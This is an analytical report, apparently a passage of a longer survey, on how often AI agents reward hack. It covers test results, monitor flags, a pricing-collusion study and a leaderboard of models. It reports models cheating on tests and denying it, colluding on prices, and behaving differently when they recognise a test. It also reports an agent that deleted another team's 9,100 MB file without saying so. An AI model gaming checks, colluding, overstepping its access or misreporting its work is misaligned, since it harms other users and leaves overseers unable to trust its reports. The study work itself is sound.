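Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that once again, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Around the same time, according to the blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models.

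### Warnings and instructions

Telling a model not to cheat is far easier than penalising cheating in training, but it seems to achieve little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) gives cheating rates under several versions of the same instructions. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. If each rate comes from about 20 attempts, as the multiples of five suggest, none of these differences is clearly more than chance.

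Warnings about monitoring also had no clear effect in a simulated market. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small reasoning model set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The researchers measured collusion on a scale from 0 (the profits of full competition) to 1 (the profits of a monopoly). It was 0.44 without a warning, 0.28 when the agents were told that someone would monitor their behaviour, and 0.44 when they were told that someone would monitor their thoughts. The margins of error are wide enough that the fall to 0.28 could be chance.

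Fines from another AI agent lowered the figure only to 0.39. The fines came to a few percent of profits, while collusion had raised profits by about 23% over the competitive level, so colluding was still profitable. Nobody was training the agents during the game, so a fine could affect them only through what they read.

The same study shows that a chain of thought can be uninformative even when no penalty has taught the model to hide anything. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its pricing anything from nearly competitive to strongly collusive. Across that range, an AI judge that read the model's reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34%.

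### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published the broadest recent comparison in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays the results from TechCrunch.

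| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. The gap between them and the bottom two is far too large to be luck, but the differences among the seven could be. If each scenario had one variant, a model would make 125 attempts, and a rate of 0.8% would mean a single hack. A model with a true rate of 4% would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Gray Swan probably used more variants, because some of the rates aren't possible with 125 attempts, but the leaders' scores still depend on few incidents.

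According to Faisal, the test counts crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as well as tricks played on a scorer. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. Such behaviour may not come from the same training flaw as fooling a programming test.

Gray Swan has ties to some of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and Anthropic and OpenAI took all the top places. However, UA.News reports that Gray Swan developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose open model was among the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

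Low cheating rates in one test don't rule out cheating elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. OpenAI's monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour against Astra as against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes to its training, from the data it used at the start to its grading during reinforcement learning. It is also using monitors more widely.

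If flags halve, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or the monitors may be catching half as much of its misbehaviour. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives a different reason to doubt the improvement. OpenAI released Sol and Astra less than two months apart, probably after similar training, so it would have had to correct serious reward hacking very quickly. This is an inference from timing, and OpenAI may have had the remedy before it finished training Sol. But OpenAI also warns in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that its tests are limited because models can recognise when they are being tested.

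A developer could test both explanations on tasks whose true result it can check without a monitor. It could run each task with and without signs that it is a test, as in the paired consequence test for AI judges, to see whether the model behaves better when it seems to be under evaluation. It could also compare the monitor's flags with the true results to see how many cheats the monitor misses, and whether that number rises from one model to the next.
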